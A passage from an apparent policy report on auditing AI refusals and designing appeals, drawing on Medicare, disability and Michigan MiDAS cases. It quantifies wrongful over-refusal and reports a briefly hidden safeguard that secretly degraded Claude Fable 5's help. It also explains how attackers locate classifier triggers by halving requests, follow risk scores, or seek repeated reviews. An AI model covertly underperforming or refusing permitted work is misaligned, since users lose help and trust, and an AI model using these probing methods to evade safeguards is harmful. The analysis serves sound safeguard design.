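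The office estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. That comes to about 1,630 patients in one week.

The same office had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The two figures are compatible because people appealed only a small share of denials, and those were much more likely to be wrong than the rest. The figures cover different years, and the 75% also includes refusals to pay for care already given.

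The audit also found that insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrong denials within three months, mostly after an appeal. Every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed was reversed, but most people who were wrongly denied did not appeal.

Some successful appeals may not have corrected an error. In 2018, insurers reversed 86,193 prior authorization denials on appeal, or about 6% of all such denials. In the audit, 2.8% of denials were both wrong and reversed. So perhaps half of the successful appeals succeeded because of new evidence or because the insurer chose to concede. The comparison is rough because the audit missed reversals that came after three months, and its 2.8% estimate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.7%.

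AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report misleading. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022), it pointed out that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. If 13% of the other 5% were wrong, wrongful denials made up about 0.7% of all requests. It is fair to quote this figure next to the 13%, but it isn't the insurers' overall error rate, because the office didn't check the approvals for mistakes.

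The method has two weaknesses that an AI company could avoid. Reviewers saw the insurer's reasons for each denial, which may have swayed them. The review also favored the insurer, because the office accepted a denial if the first physician thought the treatment unnecessary but required three physicians to agree before finding against the insurer. This imbalance probably made the 13.3% figure too low.

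The office also couldn't say how many of the denials were improper. One insurer refused an MRI scan of an injured hand because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Medicare's rule for MRI scans doesn't require one, but insurers may add their own criteria if these are no "more restrictive" than Medicare's, and CMS had not explained what that meant. An AI company's reviewers would face the same ambiguity with a classifier set to be stricter than the usage policy, as Fable 5's biology safeguards were at launch. They should record separately whether the policy allows the request and whether the classifier's stricter rule does. The company can then distinguish classifier errors from refusals caused by a rule that is too strict.

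### Choosing which refusals to check

The company first has to define what it is counting. In the inspector general's separate sample of 250 payment denials, 67 did not qualify. Some were duplicate claims, and others were bills the provider had never expected the insurer to pay. A log of AI refusals will also contain entries that should not count, such as automatic retries and the company's own tests. The company also has to choose between counting refusals and counting people. If one script triggers 50,000 blocks, a random sample of blocks may come mostly from that script. To measure how often a typical refused user is wronged, the company can pick users at random and then pick one refusal from each.

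Blocks and fallbacks leave a record that a program can find, but refusals written by the model often don't. Jordan found that searching for stock phrases misses some of these refusals, so it is safer to sample from all the requests that reached the model and have reviewers identify the refusals.

Next, the company divides the refusals into groups, called strata, and samples at random within each. Useful groupings include topic, language, type of user, and the layer that refused (classifier or model). Without strata, the sample might contain only a handful of refusals in Swahili or about virology.

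Error rates can differ widely between such groups. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small and mid-sized open models on three harmless labelling tasks. On average, the models refused 1.4% of the time when asked whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6% when rating politeness and 14.7% when rating offensiveness. Individual models' refusal rates on the offensiveness task ranged from 0% to 87%.

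Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also told the models to adopt an identity, such as a Black person or a Christian. Average refusal rates ranged from about 4% for an able-bodied person to nearly 15% for a Black person, although identity mattered less in more capable models. The exact rates mean little today because the models are old and the researchers counted refusals by their stock phrases. But their comparison of model versions is still useful, because it shows that a company can't assume an audit of one version applies to the next. Newer versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen refused less than older ones, while Google's second Gemma series refused more than its first.

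If the company samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to weight the results to match real traffic. In this invented example, it checks 1,000 refusals in each of three topics.

| Topic | Share of all refusals | Refusals checked | Found wrong | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 10% | 1,000 | 40% | 4.0 points |
| Cybersecurity | 30% | 1,000 | 15% | 4.5 points |
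| Everything else | 60% | 1,000 | 5% | 3.0 points |
| All refusals | 100% | 3,000 | | 11.5% |

Reviewers found that 600 of the 3,000 sampled refusals, or 20%, were wrong, but the company's overall rate of wrong refusals is 11.5%. The unweighted figure is too high because biology makes up a third of the sample but only a tenth of all refusals.

### Hiding the outcome and including allowed requests

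Reviewers who know that the system refused a request may look for reasons to agree with it. The company can prevent this by removing the system's reply and mixing refused requests with allowed ones in a single queue. Reviewers then see only what the user sent and decide whether the rules permit an answer.

Another reason to include allowed requests in the audit is to find those that should have been refused. An audit of refusals alone can show only that safeguards are too strict, and a company that acted on nothing else would keep loosening them. American disability law requires a check with the opposite bias. The Social Security Administration must review at least half of the disability insurance claims that state agencies allow, which can reveal mistaken awards but not mistaken denials.

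Missed harm is much harder to find than wrong refusals because it is rarer. In the invented service with 100,000 requests, five of the 98,906 requests the classifier let through were harmful. A random sample of 3,460 would probably contain none of the five. When a sample of *n* cases contains no examples of something, statisticians put the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, or 0.09% here. That would still allow for about 86 harmful requests among those let through, nearly as many as the 95 the classifier caught.

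The company can improve the audit by using the classifier's scores. It would check many of the requests that scored just below the blocking threshold, where missed harm is probably most common, and a smaller random sample of the rest. It would weight the results as before. The company still needs to sample the lower-scoring requests, because a request that an attacker has learned to disguise may score very low.

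### How many cases to check

For a simple random sample, the number of cases needed is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Here *p* is the expected error rate, *e* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If the expected error rate is 10%, a margin of one percentage point requires auditing about 3,460 cases.

| Margin of error, if 10% of refusals are wrong | Cases needed |
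|---|---:|
| ±5 points | 139 |
| ±3 points | 385 |
| ±2 points | 865 |
| ±1 point | 3,460 |

The total number of refusals doesn't appear in the formula. As long as the sample is a small part of the total, a company with a billion refusals needs no more cases than one with a million. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and measuring topics separately also adds cases. Ten topics would take 34,600 cases with a margin of one point each, or 3,850 with a margin of three points each.

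Uneven sampling can increase the number of cases an audit needs. A simple random sample of 247 denials would have given the inspector general a margin of about 4.2 points, but the actual interval ran from 4.4 points below the estimate to 6.0 points above it. The office sampled relatively few cases from the largest insurers, to spare them the paperwork, so 50 files had to represent more than 5,000 denials. Repeated refusals of the same user have a similar effect. A company learns little more from twenty blocks in one conversation about one toxin than from the first.

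Even a small audit can uncover an error that affects many cases. One payment denial in the inspector general's sample led an insurer to discover a programming error that may have affected 163 other claims.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers also make mistakes. If most refusals are correct, these mistakes don't cancel out, because reviewers have many more chances to mark a correct refusal as wrong than to miss a wrong one.

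Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. For an audit of refusals, sensitivity is the share of wrong refusals that reviewers mark as wrong, and specificity is the share of right refusals that they mark as right. Then:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

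Suppose reviewers mark 12% of refusals as wrong, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate of wrong refusals is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 8.2%. Out of 1,000 refusals, 82 are wrong and reviewers catch 74 of them. They also mark 46 of the 918 right refusals as wrong, which brings the total marked wrong to 120.

More than a third of the refusals that reviewers marked as wrong were therefore right. The formula corrects the overall rate, but it can't show which 46 cases the reviewers misjudged. A company that wanted to use the individual verdicts, for instance as training data, would have to check them again.

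The result depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 90% instead of 95%, the same 12% would imply a true rate of only 2.5%. Below 88%, the formula gives a negative number, so one of the inputs must be wrong.

The company can estimate both rates by giving a random subset of cases to a panel of its best experts, who have more time and don't know the first reviewer's decision. The panel has to examine cases the reviewer marked right as well as those marked wrong, or it will repeat the inspector general's one-sided check.

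A cheaper way to test consistency is to have two ordinary reviewers decide some of the same cases separately. With the rates above, they should disagree on about 10% of cases if their mistakes are unrelated. Social Security's judges and its Appeals Council disagreed on about 31% in the Bellmon study. If a company's reviewers disagreed that often, it would need to clarify its rules before it could learn much from an audit. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two people with the same training, or two copies of the same AI model, may make the same mistake.

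### When nobody can observe the right answer

An expert panel works as a standard only if careful reviewers can reach the right answer from the file. That is doubtful in disability cases, because nobody can directly observe whether a person can work.

Hugo Benitez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust tried to measure the errors anyway in *How Large Are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?* (2004). They took people in a national survey of older Americans who had applied for disability benefits between 1992 and 1996, and compared the government's final decision, after any appeals, with whether the applicants described themselves as disabled. They assumed that each person had a true disability status that no one observes, and that the decision and the self-report were both noisy signs of it, with errors that balance out on average. They then used the pattern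 of agreement and disagreement between the two to estimate how often the decisions were wrong.

They concluded that about 20% of the people who received benefits were not disabled, and that about 60% of those finally turned down were disabled. The 60% applies only to a fairly small group, so it doesn't mean the system as a whole is worse than chance. If wrong awards and wrong denials are equally numerous, the two percentages imply that about 75 of every 100 applicants eventually receive benefits. The government then makes 15 wrong awards among those 75 and 15 wrong denials among the other 25.

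The 60% may be too high, because applicants have reason to exaggerate. Someone who has stopped working and lost a claim may justify his situation by telling an interviewer that he can't work. He may also mean only that he can't do his old job, while the legal test is whether he could do other work. If half of the 15 people counted as wrongly denied could work, the 60% would fall to 30%.

In a companion paper, Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky, Rust and others tested for exaggeration and could not reject the hypothesis that self-reports matched the government's decisions on average. This is some evidence against large-scale exaggeration, but it doesn't show that either measure matches the legal standard, because both could be too generous or both too strict.

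More recently, Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Disability Insurance*, linked survey answers to administrative records and also found widespread false rejections. Among applicants with a work disability, women were 12.8 percentage points more likely than men to be rejected, after adjusting for health conditions, occupation and demographics. The gap arose because assessors judged that women had more remaining ability to work.

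The Social Security Administration's own quality reviews have typically put the accuracy of state agencies' first decisions in the mid to high nineties, but the estimates by Benitez-Silva and his co-authors imply that about 30% of final decisions were wrong.

Both can be roughly right because they measure different things. A quality reviewer checks whether the examiner followed the agency's rules and whether the file supports the result. The economists ask whether the person could really work. If the rules or the usual way of reading a file lead examiners to underestimate women's disabilities, a reviewer who follows the same practice will approve the wrong denial.

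Like the quality review, an AI company's audit can measure how consistently the company applies its policy to what is in the record. A low error rate on that measure is valuable, but the company needs evidence from outside the record to learn whether it is refusing people with legitimate purposes.

### What the record leaves out

Some verdicts depend on facts that only the user knows. If reviewers have to answer yes or no in those cases, their guesses are counted as findings. A third verdict, "depends on facts not in the record", is more honest. If reviewers find that 6% of refusals were wrong based on the record and another 10% depend on missing facts, the company can report that between 6% and 16% were wrong.

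It could narrow that range by asking a random sample of refused users what they were trying to do. Some won't reply, and attackers will lie, so the answers would be useful but noisy, like the disability self-reports. Documents could settle a few cases, such as those that depend on a person's profession.

Reviewers should use this third verdict sparingly, because missing information can be a poor excuse for a refusal. In one case in the inspector general's audit, an insurer denied a scan to an 81-year-old woman with cancer of the uterus. It reversed the denial five weeks later, after her doctor appealed and sent more information. The physicians found that the original request already justified the scan, even though the later information made the denial look reasonable.

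Privacy limits what reviewers can see. People tell AI models about their illnesses and legal troubles, and many would not expect a stranger to read those conversations. Removing names helps, but the details that identify a user often also explain the request. Asking users for permission protects them better, but it brings back the self-selection problem with appeals, since those who agree may differ from those who don't.

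Short retention periods also make audits harder. The inspector general asked for files three months after the denials. An AI company that deleted conversations after 30 days would have nothing left to review by then. It would have to sample refusals as they happen and either review them within the 30 days or keep that small sample longer, under strict access rules and with notice to users. It could instead have an AI reviewer judge each sampled case immediately and store only the verdict. That protects privacy well, but nobody could later check whether the AI reviewer was right.

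The company may be unable to audit some conversations, for instance because a business customer's contract forbids storing them. If those made up 20% of refusals and the audit found that 8.2% of the others were wrong, the rate for all refusals could be anywhere from 6.6% to 26.6%. The company could ask such customers to audit a sample themselves and send back only the totals. A hospital, for example, could have its own pharmacists review the refusals without sharing any patient's details.

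## Telling people they were refused, and what filing should cost

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. If they know about it but not the reason, they can't tell whether it was wrong or what evidence would help overturn it. An AI company could build an excellent appeals process and still receive few good appeals if its refusals look like software errors.

### How Michigan's software decided that people had committed fraud

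In October 2013, Michigan began running its unemployment benefits through a computer system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). When MiDAS flagged a claim, for instance after a former employer disputed it, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (6th Cir. 2023), MiDAS then applied a fixed sequence of if-then rules. Certain multiple-choice answers, or a failure to reply, led to a finding of fraud. Claimants had 30 days to object before the finding became final. The state could then demand repayment with penalties, seize tax refunds and garnish wages.

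In the same case, the lower court found that the questionnaire gave claimants almost no idea what they were accused of. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), the form mentioned "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" and warned that the agency would otherwise rely on "available information", without describing that information. The later fraud notice read, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information". A separate notice explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but the agency sent it only with the fraud finding. The judge thought the agency gained little by withholding its grounds and could have added a basic reason just by editing a form letter.

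Many people may never have read the forms, which often arrived long after they had stopped claiming. Patti Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, but the agency sent her questionnaire in May 2014 and found fraud a year later because she had not replied. It mailed Kristen Mendyk's notices to an address she said she had left in 2011. One letter to Michelle Davison came back undeliverable, and she later gave the agency a new address through a homeless shelter. The Associated Press (2017) described another lawsuit alleging that the state had sent questions to online accounts where claimants never saw them.

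But someone had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. She testified that she had probably seen the documents and might not have read them. Making a notice easy to find does little good if nothing in it shows people why it matters.

The courts left open whether the notices were lawful. The lower court called them inadequate, but in 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled for the two remaining officials on the narrower ground that no earlier case had clearly established that notices like these were unlawful. It noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had time to object before the state took any money from them.

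Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. It then reviewed every fraud finding since October 2013 that nobody had appealed, as the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports.

| Who made the original finding | Unappealed cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---:|---:|
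| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | About 70% |

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total. If the state had waited for people to appeal, roughly 44,000 wrong findings would have stood. Shavell's theory that people will appeal wrong decisions assumes that they know about those decisions, and in Michigan many apparently did not.

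In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. A notice that combined the overpayment and the fraud accusation would have made it hard for an honest person to know what to dispute.

People more often quote an error rate of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported from an earlier check of some of the cases. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) repeated it as the state auditor's finding from 22,000 cases. But by 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers had conceded that they took the figure from news articles and that the state had never produced the auditor's report. The 2017 figures are safer to use because the state published the number of cases they were based on.

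### From hidden to visible safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Michigan tried to tell people, but Anthropic deliberately hid one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards when it launched the model on June 9, 2026. The safeguard covered work on building frontier language models, the most advanced kind. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quoted the original wording from the system card, the technical report that Anthropic publishes with a model, which described interventions that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on tasks such as designing AI chips. Users would get worse help without being told. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that critics accused the company of "secret sabotage".

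Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff" and its promise that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Developers would also receive a reason. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the revision under June 11.

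Anthropic also said it had hidden the safeguard so that it could release the model quickly. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by altering a request until the notice disappears, so the company has to spend time making it robust. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with "very few false positives".

Giving notice has a real drawback. A safeguard that can withstand probing may have to cover more harmless requests, so some people who would have received a full answer now get a fallback. But without notice, users couldn't report false positives, so Anthropic had no complaints to check its estimate against. A secretly weakened answer can also do more damage than an open refusal. A researcher might build on bad code or abandon a method that works, whereas with a notice she would have switched to another model.

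Notice can still fail to reach someone who uses an AI model through another company's product. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warned developers that refusals came with no message and that they had to write one for their users. Anthropic now sends a category and usually a short explanation, but the developer decides whether to pass them on. In October it began letting developers identify their customers, so that it could restrict or ban one person instead of the whole organisation. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe optional alerts to the organisation about those restrictions. If the maker of a study app ignores the alert, the student is in much the same position as Mendyk, whose mail went to her old address. Anthropic could fix this by requiring developers to show refusal and ban notices to the people affected.

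### What a useful notice contains

A refused user needs five pieces of information. The last column shows what Anthropic supplies for a classifier's block or fallback.

| Information | Why the user needs it | What Anthropic supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Which layer refused | Rewording or retrying may work on the model but not on a classifier | A notice of the switch in the app, or a "refusal" status for developers |
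| The category of rule | It can reveal that the system mistook the subject | A category for developers, which is sometimes blank |
| What triggered the refusal | The cause may be something the user didn't type | No location |
| What evidence would change the decision | She can send the right document, or none | General advice about verified access for cybersecurity |
| How to appeal | She needs a route and a deadline | A feedback function, with no promised answer |

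The third row matters because Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads. Suppose the nursing student asks a harmless question, but Claude's web search returns a page about poisons that triggers a refusal. She could reword her question repeatedly without removing the cause.

Anthropic already gives better guidance in one category, requests for the model's internal reasoning. Its developer documentation lists typical causes of refusal, such as a prompt section that tells the model to write out its thoughts. Anthropic warns that the wording may be in a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) or a tool description, and suggests replacing it with a request for a short explanation, which a developer can do immediately.

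The evidence line should be specific and honest. A question such as "Which course does this handout come from?" takes a few seconds to answer, whereas people may write a long explanation if asked to "provide more context". If the rule applies whatever the person's purpose, the notice should make that clear so that nobody gathers documents about their purpose unnecessarily.

### What detailed reasons teach an attacker

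Michigan had little to lose by explaining itself, but an AI company's explanations can help attackers. The risk depends on how much detail the company reveals and what attackers could learn without it.

Suppose a request has 16 paragraphs and one of them triggers the block. An attacker can delete half, resend the rest, and see whether it is still blocked. This shows which half contains the trigger, and repeating the test finds the paragraph in four tries. The student doesn't think of testing her homework this way, so if the company withholds the location, she never finds out which paragraph was the problem. The search is harder if several paragraphs contribute or the classifier reacts to their combination. Even so, withholding the location offers weak protection unless the company also limits retries.

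Other details help attackers much more. If they can see a risk score, they can keep every rewrite that lowers it. A suggested safer wording can show them how to disguise a harmful request. If the company tells users that pharmacists may have the answer, many will falsely claim to be pharmacists, so it can safely reveal that exception only if it checks credentials.

A reasonable compromise is to tell all users which layer refused the request, which category it was flagged under and where the trigger appeared, without revealing scores or thresholds to anyone. For the most dangerous subjects, the company could name the file but not the page. It could give a fuller explanation to users whose identity it has checked, or show the details to an independent reviewer when it can't show them to the user.

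### Two laws that require reasons

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict content a user has posted or suspend an account. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the law or contract term involved and the ways to challenge the decision. Deceptive, high-volume commercial content is exempt, so platforms don't have to help spammers evade detection. Lawmakers wrote the article with posted content in mind, and it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that declines to answer a private question.

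Since January 2026, a rule from CMS, the US Medicare agency, has required Medicare Advantage insurers and several other kinds of health plan to give a specific reason when they deny prior authorization for medical items and services, but not drugs. The reason goes to the doctor who made the request, and one of CMS's aims was to help doctors resubmit requests successfully. Separate rules cover telling patients about their right to appeal.

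The European approach mainly helps people contest a decision, while the American rule also helps them fix their request. People refused by an AI need both kinds of help, because some requests are fine as they stand and others are missing a fact. The spam exception is also worth copying. A company with strong evidence that an account is running an automated attack could send it a bare notice, as long as the account holder can still appeal.

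### Setting the cost of filing

Under the filing rule, people appeal when their expected gain exceeds the burden of filing. The company sets much of that burden through its forms, deadlines, identity checks and fees. A heavier burden will deter mostly weak appeals if people have some idea of how strong their cases are and the burden is about equally hard for everyone to bear. A company that gives vague reasons for its refusals makes it harder for people to judge their cases, so it has little justification for charging them to appeal.

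In July 2013, the British government introduced employment tribunal fees of up to £1,200 for a worker's claim against an employer, partly to discourage weak claims. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court found a lasting fall in claims of roughly two thirds. If the fees had mainly removed weak claims, the share that succeeded should have risen, but the Court noted that it was consistently lower than before. It struck the fees down as a barrier to justice. Poorer workers could apply for a reduction and tribunals could order losing employers to repay the fee, but neither measure prevented the fall in claims.

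Inconvenience can have the same effect as a fee. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied closures of US Social Security field offices, where people get help with disability claims. After a closure, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by 16%. The effects were largest for applicants with moderately severe conditions and those with little education. The study covered applications rather than appeals, but filing an appeal takes similar effort and confidence.

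A refundable deposit looks fairer than a fee. If the company takes a $20 deposit and returns it when an appeal succeeds, someone with an 80% chance of winning expects to lose $4, while someone with a 10% chance expects to lose $18. The scripted attacker in the earlier example, who expected to gain $10 from each appeal, would now expect to lose almost $20.

The deposit works less well for people who underestimate their chances. A wrongly refused user might value the answer at $20, value the effort of appealing at $3 and put her chance of winning at only 30%. She would file a free appeal, because her expected gain of $6 exceeds the $3 of effort. With a $20 deposit, she would also expect to lose $14, so she wouldn't file, even if her true chance of winning were 90%. Someone without $20 to spare can't file at all.

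The company could avoid most of this harm by making the first few appeals each month free and asking for a deposit only after several failed appeals. The Digital Services Act similarly lets users complain to online platforms free of charge, but after a warning, platforms must temporarily stop handling complaints from people who frequently file plainly unfounded ones. Attackers would open more accounts to get more free appeals, so a free allowance works only if new accounts are hard to create in bulk.

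Forms and identity checks are easier to get right. The company already has the request, the time and the classifier's result, so it should fill those in on the form and ask the user only for the missing fact. An identity check takes honest users time and reduces their privacy, and some will abandon a good appeal rather than upload a passport, so the company should require one only where identity would change the answer.

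Deadlines mostly penalise people who learn of a decision late. A claimant before the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) argued that her time to appeal should not have started until she had actual notice of the fraud accusations. An AI company can easily start the deadline at actual notice, because its software can record when it displayed the notice. The length of the deadline partly depends on how long the company keeps conversations. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Fable 5.2, so a longer deadline would mean either keeping refused requests for longer or asking the user to supply the text again. Once someone appeals, the company should preserve the record until it has decided the case. The Digital Services Act gives platform users at least six months to complain, which seems longer than necessary for most single refusals but about right for a ban.

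### Paying for a blocked request

Anthropic doesn't charge for feedback on a refusal, but it does charge for some refusals. It had stopped billing developers for requests that Claude refused before producing any output, according to an entry from about the start of June 2026 in its *Claude Platform* release notes. These refusals didn't count against rate limits either, according to its June documentation. On September 24, Anthropic resumed billing for these refusals in three categories: biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Refused requests now count against rate limits too.

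Anthropic's stated aim is to disrupt attacks on its safeguards, and free refusals do let an attacker test thousands of wordings. But the charge for a short test is tiny. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the sample refusal in Anthropic's documentation, with 412 input tokens, would cost a third of a cent. Ten thousand such attempts would cost about $33, which is unlikely to stop an attacker who expects to gain thousands of dollars. The charge matters more to someone sending millions of requests or very long ones, and the rate limits probably slow both.

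Anthropic says in its developer documentation that it chose the categories because they have low "volumes" of false positives, while on its help page it mentions low rates. A low volume is a weaker assurance than a low rate, because a category with only 60 blocks would have few false positives even if 50 of those blocks were wrong.

A wrongful refusal costs the user more as the conversation gets longer. If a biologist's request includes 200,000 tokens of research papers, she pays $1.60 for the blocked request. If it then falls back to Opus 5, which costs $5 per million input tokens, she pays another $1.00 for the weaker model to process the same papers. Leaving aside the output and any discounts for repeated text, she pays over 60% more than if Fable had processed them once. Anthropic's credit after a fallback covers the cost of storing the conversation again for the second model, not the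 cost of the blocked request.

The charge also makes editing and retrying more expensive, because users pay about the same amount again for each blocked attempt. A better rule would keep the charge but refund it automatically whenever the company finds a block was wrong, whether through an appeal, an audit or a later fix to the classifier. Michigan's refunds, more than $20.8 million in all, went to people who had never appealed. Attackers would rarely qualify for a refund, so the charge would deter them about as much as it does now.

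### A model notice

Suppose the nursing student attaches a lecture handout of about 20,000 tokens and pays for what she uses, at Fable 5.2's prices. A biology classifier blocks the request because of one page, and the service falls back to a weaker model. If the company's rules allow questions about published teaching material, its notice could read:

> The model you chose did not answer this request. A less capable model wrote the reply below. An automated biology check stopped your request. No person has reviewed it, and we are not accusing you of misuse. The cause was the discussion of toxins on page 14 of your file "lecture-6.pdf", not your typed question. Our rules allow questions about published teaching material, so if page 14 comes from a course or textbook, you can send us the title or a link. You don't need to prove who you are. You can appeal by selecting "Review this block" within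 30 days of seeing this notice. Appealing is free, and we already have your request and file. We will send you a decision with reasons within 24 hours. In the meantime, you can remove the page and try again without affecting your appeal. We charged you 16 cents for the blocked request and will refund it automatically if we find that the block was wrong.

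## Who decides the appeal, and in how many stages

Suppose a service refuses a million requests a day, users appeal 1% of the refusals, and a person spends ten minutes on each appeal. Reviewing the 10,000 daily appeals would take about 1,667 hours, or about 208 reviewers working eight-hour days. If users appealed as often as Medicare Advantage patients do (11.5%), the service would need about 2,400 reviewers.

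The company would need still more reviewers, because they take weekends, holidays and breaks. If each reads appeals for six hours a day on 220 days a year, the company would have to employ about 460 people at the lower appeal rate and 5,300 at the higher one. At $5 an appeal, the reviews would cost roughly $18 million or $210 million a year. Much of that money would go to questions like the nursing student's, where a human review costs more than the answer is worth to her. Software therefore has to decide most appeals, and the design problem is choosing which ones people should read.

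### A sequence of four stages

One workable arrangement starts with an immediate automated check and ends outside the company.

| Stage | Time limit | Evidence | Power | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated second look | 1 minute | The whole conversation and its files, plus one fact from the user | Can release ordinary requests, but must pass on the most dangerous subjects | Answer the request, refund the charge |
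| Human review | 24 hours | The same, plus the user's explanation and a reply to one question | Can reverse all or part of the refusal | Answer all or part of the request, refund, clear the flag from the account |
| Specialist review | 3 days, or 1 hour in an emergency | Credentials, project documents, a conversation with the user | Can also set aside a classifier's stricter rule where the company's policy allows the work | Exempt a project for a fixed period, restore an account |
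| Outside body | 30 days | The company's full file, including the rule and the classifier's result | Can bind the company on accounts and refunds, and make it reconsider a dangerous request | Restore the account, refund, publish reasons |

People shouldn't have to go through every stage. The doctor whose patient may have botulism should go straight to a specialist, and a banned developer should start with a human reviewer. If the company misses a deadline, the appeal should move to the next stage automatically, so that the company never benefits from delay.

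If a reviewer lifts a classifier's block, the request goes back to the model, which may itself refuse. The company should therefore close the appeal only when the user has an answer. For a developer whose software needed the reply within seconds, an answer the next day is useless, and a refund and an exemption for the project would help more. Some remedies, such as unblocking one user of another company's app, need engineering before anyone can grant them.

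### When a second AI review repeats the first one's mistake

The automated second look helps only if it correctly judges the cases that the classifier got wrong. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 100 requests, and the reviewing model misjudges 10% of harmless requests across ordinary traffic. If its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, it will uphold about 10 of the 100 blocks. But suppose both systems learned from examples that made any named toxin look suspicious, and 60 of the 100 requests name one. The reviewer will uphold those 60 blocks and about four of the rest. If the company tested the reviewer only on ordinary traffic, it would expect about 10 wrong blocks to be upheld instead of about 64.

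A random audit can reveal whether the reviewing model shares a blind spot with the system that made the refusals. The company gives the reviewing model the wrong refusals that the audit found, then compares the model's error rate on them with its error rate on harmless requests in general. Some gap is normal, because some cases are hard for any reviewer. But if human experts find the same cases easy, the gap probably comes from a shared blind spot.

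TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who moderate online platforms, describes the same trade-off with human reviewers. An appeal that copies the original review keeps decisions consistent but is more likely to repeat errors the original process caused. If the appeal process differs too much, the two processes can repeatedly reverse each other's decisions.

Running the same check again on appeal adds little beyond random variation. A company can make the second review more independent by using a model from another developer, hiding the classifier's score from it, or asking it a different question, such as which clause of the policy the request breaks. Adding new evidence is the most dependable method, since even two copies of one model can reach different answers if only the second is told that the disputed page comes from a published textbook.

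Repeated reviews help attackers more than students. If each independent review wrongly releases 2% of harmful requests, someone who gets ten reviews of one request has an 18% chance of getting it released. The company should therefore allow one automated review per request and treat a lightly reworded copy as the same request. TSPA thinks blatant bad actors seldom appeal. That may be true when a successful appeal only restores a post, but here it could give them the dangerous answer they asked for.

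The association also notes that platforms tend to use automation in appeals only to sort cases, decide the least important ones, and reject people who abuse the system. Most single refusals would be among the least important cases, but bans would not.

### What triage and grouping save

At the higher appeal rate, the company receives 115,000 appeals a day. If the automated review reverses 40% of the refusals, 69,000 remain, which would still occupy about 1,440 reviewers. If the company sent human reviewers only the 10% with the highest stakes and a random 2% of the others, they would read about 8,100 appeals a day, which takes 170 reviewers.

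The remaining 61,000 or so people get a final answer from a machine. If reviewers find that 20% of the random sample were wrongly upheld, the company can infer that about 12,000 people a day get a wrong answer. It can then decide whether to hire more reviewers or repair the automated check. Without the sample, it would save slightly more money but have no estimate of how many refusals were wrongly upheld.

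Appeals are hard to sort by stakes because anyone can mark theirs "urgent", and a frightened patient may describe an emergency so vaguely that software ranks it as idle curiosity. For someone like the virologist, the company should judge the stakes by everything it has refused her that month, not just the latest question.

Grouping similar appeals also saves time, because reviewers can read a sample instead of every appeal. Suppose 20,000 of the 69,000 appeals concern one textbook chapter that a classifier update has started to block. Reading them all would take 417 working days, while reading a random 60 would take ten hours. If all 60 were harmless, the company might release the whole group.

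That would be sensible for a history chapter. But for a chapter on toxins, up to about 5% of the requests, or 1,000, could still be dangerous even if all 60 sampled cases were harmless. Reading 3,000 and finding them all harmless would lower that limit to about 0.1%, or 20 requests. This would take 63 working days, 85% less time than reading everything.

Refusing a group of appeals in bulk carries the opposite risk, because a pharmacist's appeal may look like thousands of others except for the sentence about her job. If a user has supplied a new fact, a person or an automated system should consider it before the company rejects the appeal.

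A company can also group the refusals that one person receives. The Social Security Advisory Committee's *Decision Making and Mandatory Reconsideration* (2016) quotes a British tribunal judge on claimants who had received two or three official decisions about what they saw as a single problem. Judges used to admit late appeals against all the decisions and hear them together. Once claimants had to request an internal review of each decision, many challenged one and lost the chance to challenge the others. An appeal against one refusal should cover every related refusal, unless the user chooses otherwise.

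### Britain's compulsory second look

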